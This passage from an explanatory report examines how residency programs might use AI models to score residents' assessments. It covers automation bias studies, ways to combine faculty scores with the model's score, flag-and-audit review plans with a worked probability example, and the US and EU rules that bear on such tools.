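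The model's explanations aren't a dependable safeguard either. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, explanations sometimes make people trust wrong answers more, and people defer to AI more when an answer is hard to check. A short quotation from the transcript should therefore help a reviewer more than a paragraph of fluent reasoning. No study appears to have tested this with faculty who review residents' scores.

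### Score first, check the flags or audit at random

A program could have faculty score each performance before they see the model's score. *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024) used this design with 10 trainee teachers and 5 experienced ones, who graded 50 essays alone and could then revise their grades after seeing the model's. The first score stays on record, so anyone can see when a reviewer changed a score. The disadvantage is that faculty do all the work they did before and then also have to consider the model's score.

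Scoring before seeing the AI's assessment reduces the risk of anchoring but doesn't remove it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own estimate and then saw an AI's advice. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they dropped a correct judgment for a wrong one. The advice influenced them more under time pressure, which most faculty would also face. Whether the AI goes first or second may also matter less than hoped. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a randomized trial by Everett's team in which physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources in either order. Neither arrangement was clearly better than the AI alone.

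It is sensible to leave two independent scores unchanged. If they are close, the program can average them or keep the faculty score. If they are far apart, another faculty member scores the performance without seeing either. This way, the first reviewer isn't persuaded to change a correct score.

Reviewing only selected cases saves much more time. *CHiLLER* (Raikote, Miliou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that grades short answers and sends the ones it is least certain about to a teacher. It sent 29 of 180 answers (16.1%), and these included 75% of the large grading errors. A random selection of the same size would be expected to include about 16% of them, so the system was very good at choosing what to review. However, a quarter of the large errors still didn't reach a teacher, because the model gave little sign of uncertainty about those answers.

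Suppose a residency program collects 200 assessments in half a year, and 20 of them are below standard. A model flags 16 of those 20, along with 18 that are acceptable. Faculty who review only the flagged assessments read 34 instead of 200, but they miss four of the 20 that are below standard.

The program could also have faculty audit a random sample of the 166 assessments that the model didn't flag. If they audit 20, the chance of finding at least one of the four unacceptable ones is only about 40%. The chance of finding none is 0.595, which is the number of ways to choose 20 from the 162 acceptable assessments divided by the number of ways to choose 20 from all 166.

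| Review plan | Assessments to review | Below-standard assessments that faculty see, on average | Chance of finding at least one of the four misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags only | 34 | 16 of 20 | 0% |
| Flags and 20 random others | 54 | 16.5 of 20 | 40% |
| Flags and 72 random others | 106 | 17.7 of 20 | 90% |
| Everything | 200 | 20 of 20 | 100% |

A small random audit is therefore a poor way to find individual residents who need help. It is meant to estimate how often the model misses a problem, and 20 assessments aren't many for that either. If faculty audited 20 and found no problems, the model could still have missed problems in about 20 of the 166. The estimate improves as audits accumulate, but the program has to start again when the model or prompt changes.

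Faculty could review the unflagged assessments with the lowest scores to find more of the ones the model should have flagged. This would catch assessments the model nearly flagged, but not those where it scored a performance far too high, so a program also needs some random checks.

False flags can also harm residents. Eighteen acceptable performances reach a reviewer with a warning attached, and if the reviewer wrongly upholds one in six, three will be recorded as below standard. Faculty can guard against this by mixing the 34 flagged assessments with the 20 random ones and scoring all 54 without seeing the model's scores or knowing which ones it flagged. This takes no more reviews than the second plan in the table, and it both tests the model and protects residents.

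Repeated assessment helps too, but less than a simple calculation suggests. If the model has a 20% chance of missing each below-standard performance, and the misses are unrelated, it should miss three in a row from the same resident less than 1% of the time. But if the model scores a resident's fluency and confidence as skill, it could miss all three for the same reason.

For practice feedback, it is probably enough for faculty to review flagged assessments and a random sample. For a milestone rating or anything more serious, the four misses are too many, and a faculty member should assess every resident before seeing the model's score.

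### What the rules require

In the United States, ACGME's current rules on evaluating residents don't mention AI, but several limit what a program can hand over to it. The rules require multiple evaluators, and running one model five times wouldn't plausibly satisfy that. Residents must be able to see their evaluations. Program directors must follow institutional policies when they make plans for residents who aren't progressing, and must ensure that the program follows the institution's grievance and due-process policies when it suspends, dismisses, or declines to promote or reappoint a resident. At the end of training, the director must verify that the resident is ready for autonomous practice, in a final evaluation that becomes part of the resident's permanent record.

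ACGME's current rule requires documentation of an evaluation but doesn't specify who must write it. The revision proposed in September 2026 would require faculty members to "perform" a written assessment. A faculty member who edits an AI draft of their own observations could probably meet that requirement, but it would be much harder to argue that a model's comment is a faculty member's assessment if no faculty member has read it.

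Privacy law is a separate constraint. In the US, the health privacy law HIPAA covers recordings and notes that identify patients, so a hospital generally needs a suitable contract before it sends them to an outside AI company. It is less clear which rules apply to residents' own assessments, because residents are both trainees and employees, and the federal law on student records may not cover all of them. In Europe, *The Right to Explanation* (2025) argues that the General Data Protection Regulation mainly gives people a right to information about automated decisions. It is disputed whether the regulation also gives them a right to a detailed explanation.

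The EU's AI Act is more specific. *Annex III*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists systems that evaluate learning outcomes in education and vocational training as high-risk. It also lists systems that evaluate workers' performance, which matters because residents are usually hospital employees. A faculty member's approval doesn't take a scoring system out of this category, according to the examples in the European Commission's *Education and vocational training*. A tool that only proposes grades is still high-risk if the grades count toward a final evaluation.

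In the same examples, a practice tool that gives feedback only to learners is outside the category, but one that produces progress reports is inside it if teachers use those reports to decide grades. A residency program could therefore change a tool's legal status by letting the competency committee see its scores. The European Commission also describes an exemption for tools that check instructors' past grading for unusual patterns, as long as a person investigates the findings. Using a model to look for unusually strict supervisors might qualify.

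These high-risk rules don't apply until December 2, 2027, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the original date as August 2, 2026, but an amendment earlier in 2026 postponed it.

When the Act's rules for high-risk systems do apply, *Article 14* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) will require developers to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It also calls for the people overseeing them to stay aware of automation bias, although the experiments with radiologists and physicians suggest that awareness alone won't do much. The Act's right to an explanation may be more useful to a resident. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, a person can ask what role a high-risk system played in a decision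 that seriously harms their interests, and what the main elements of the decision were. A residency program could answer if it had kept the faculty member's original score, the model's score and the reason for any change.
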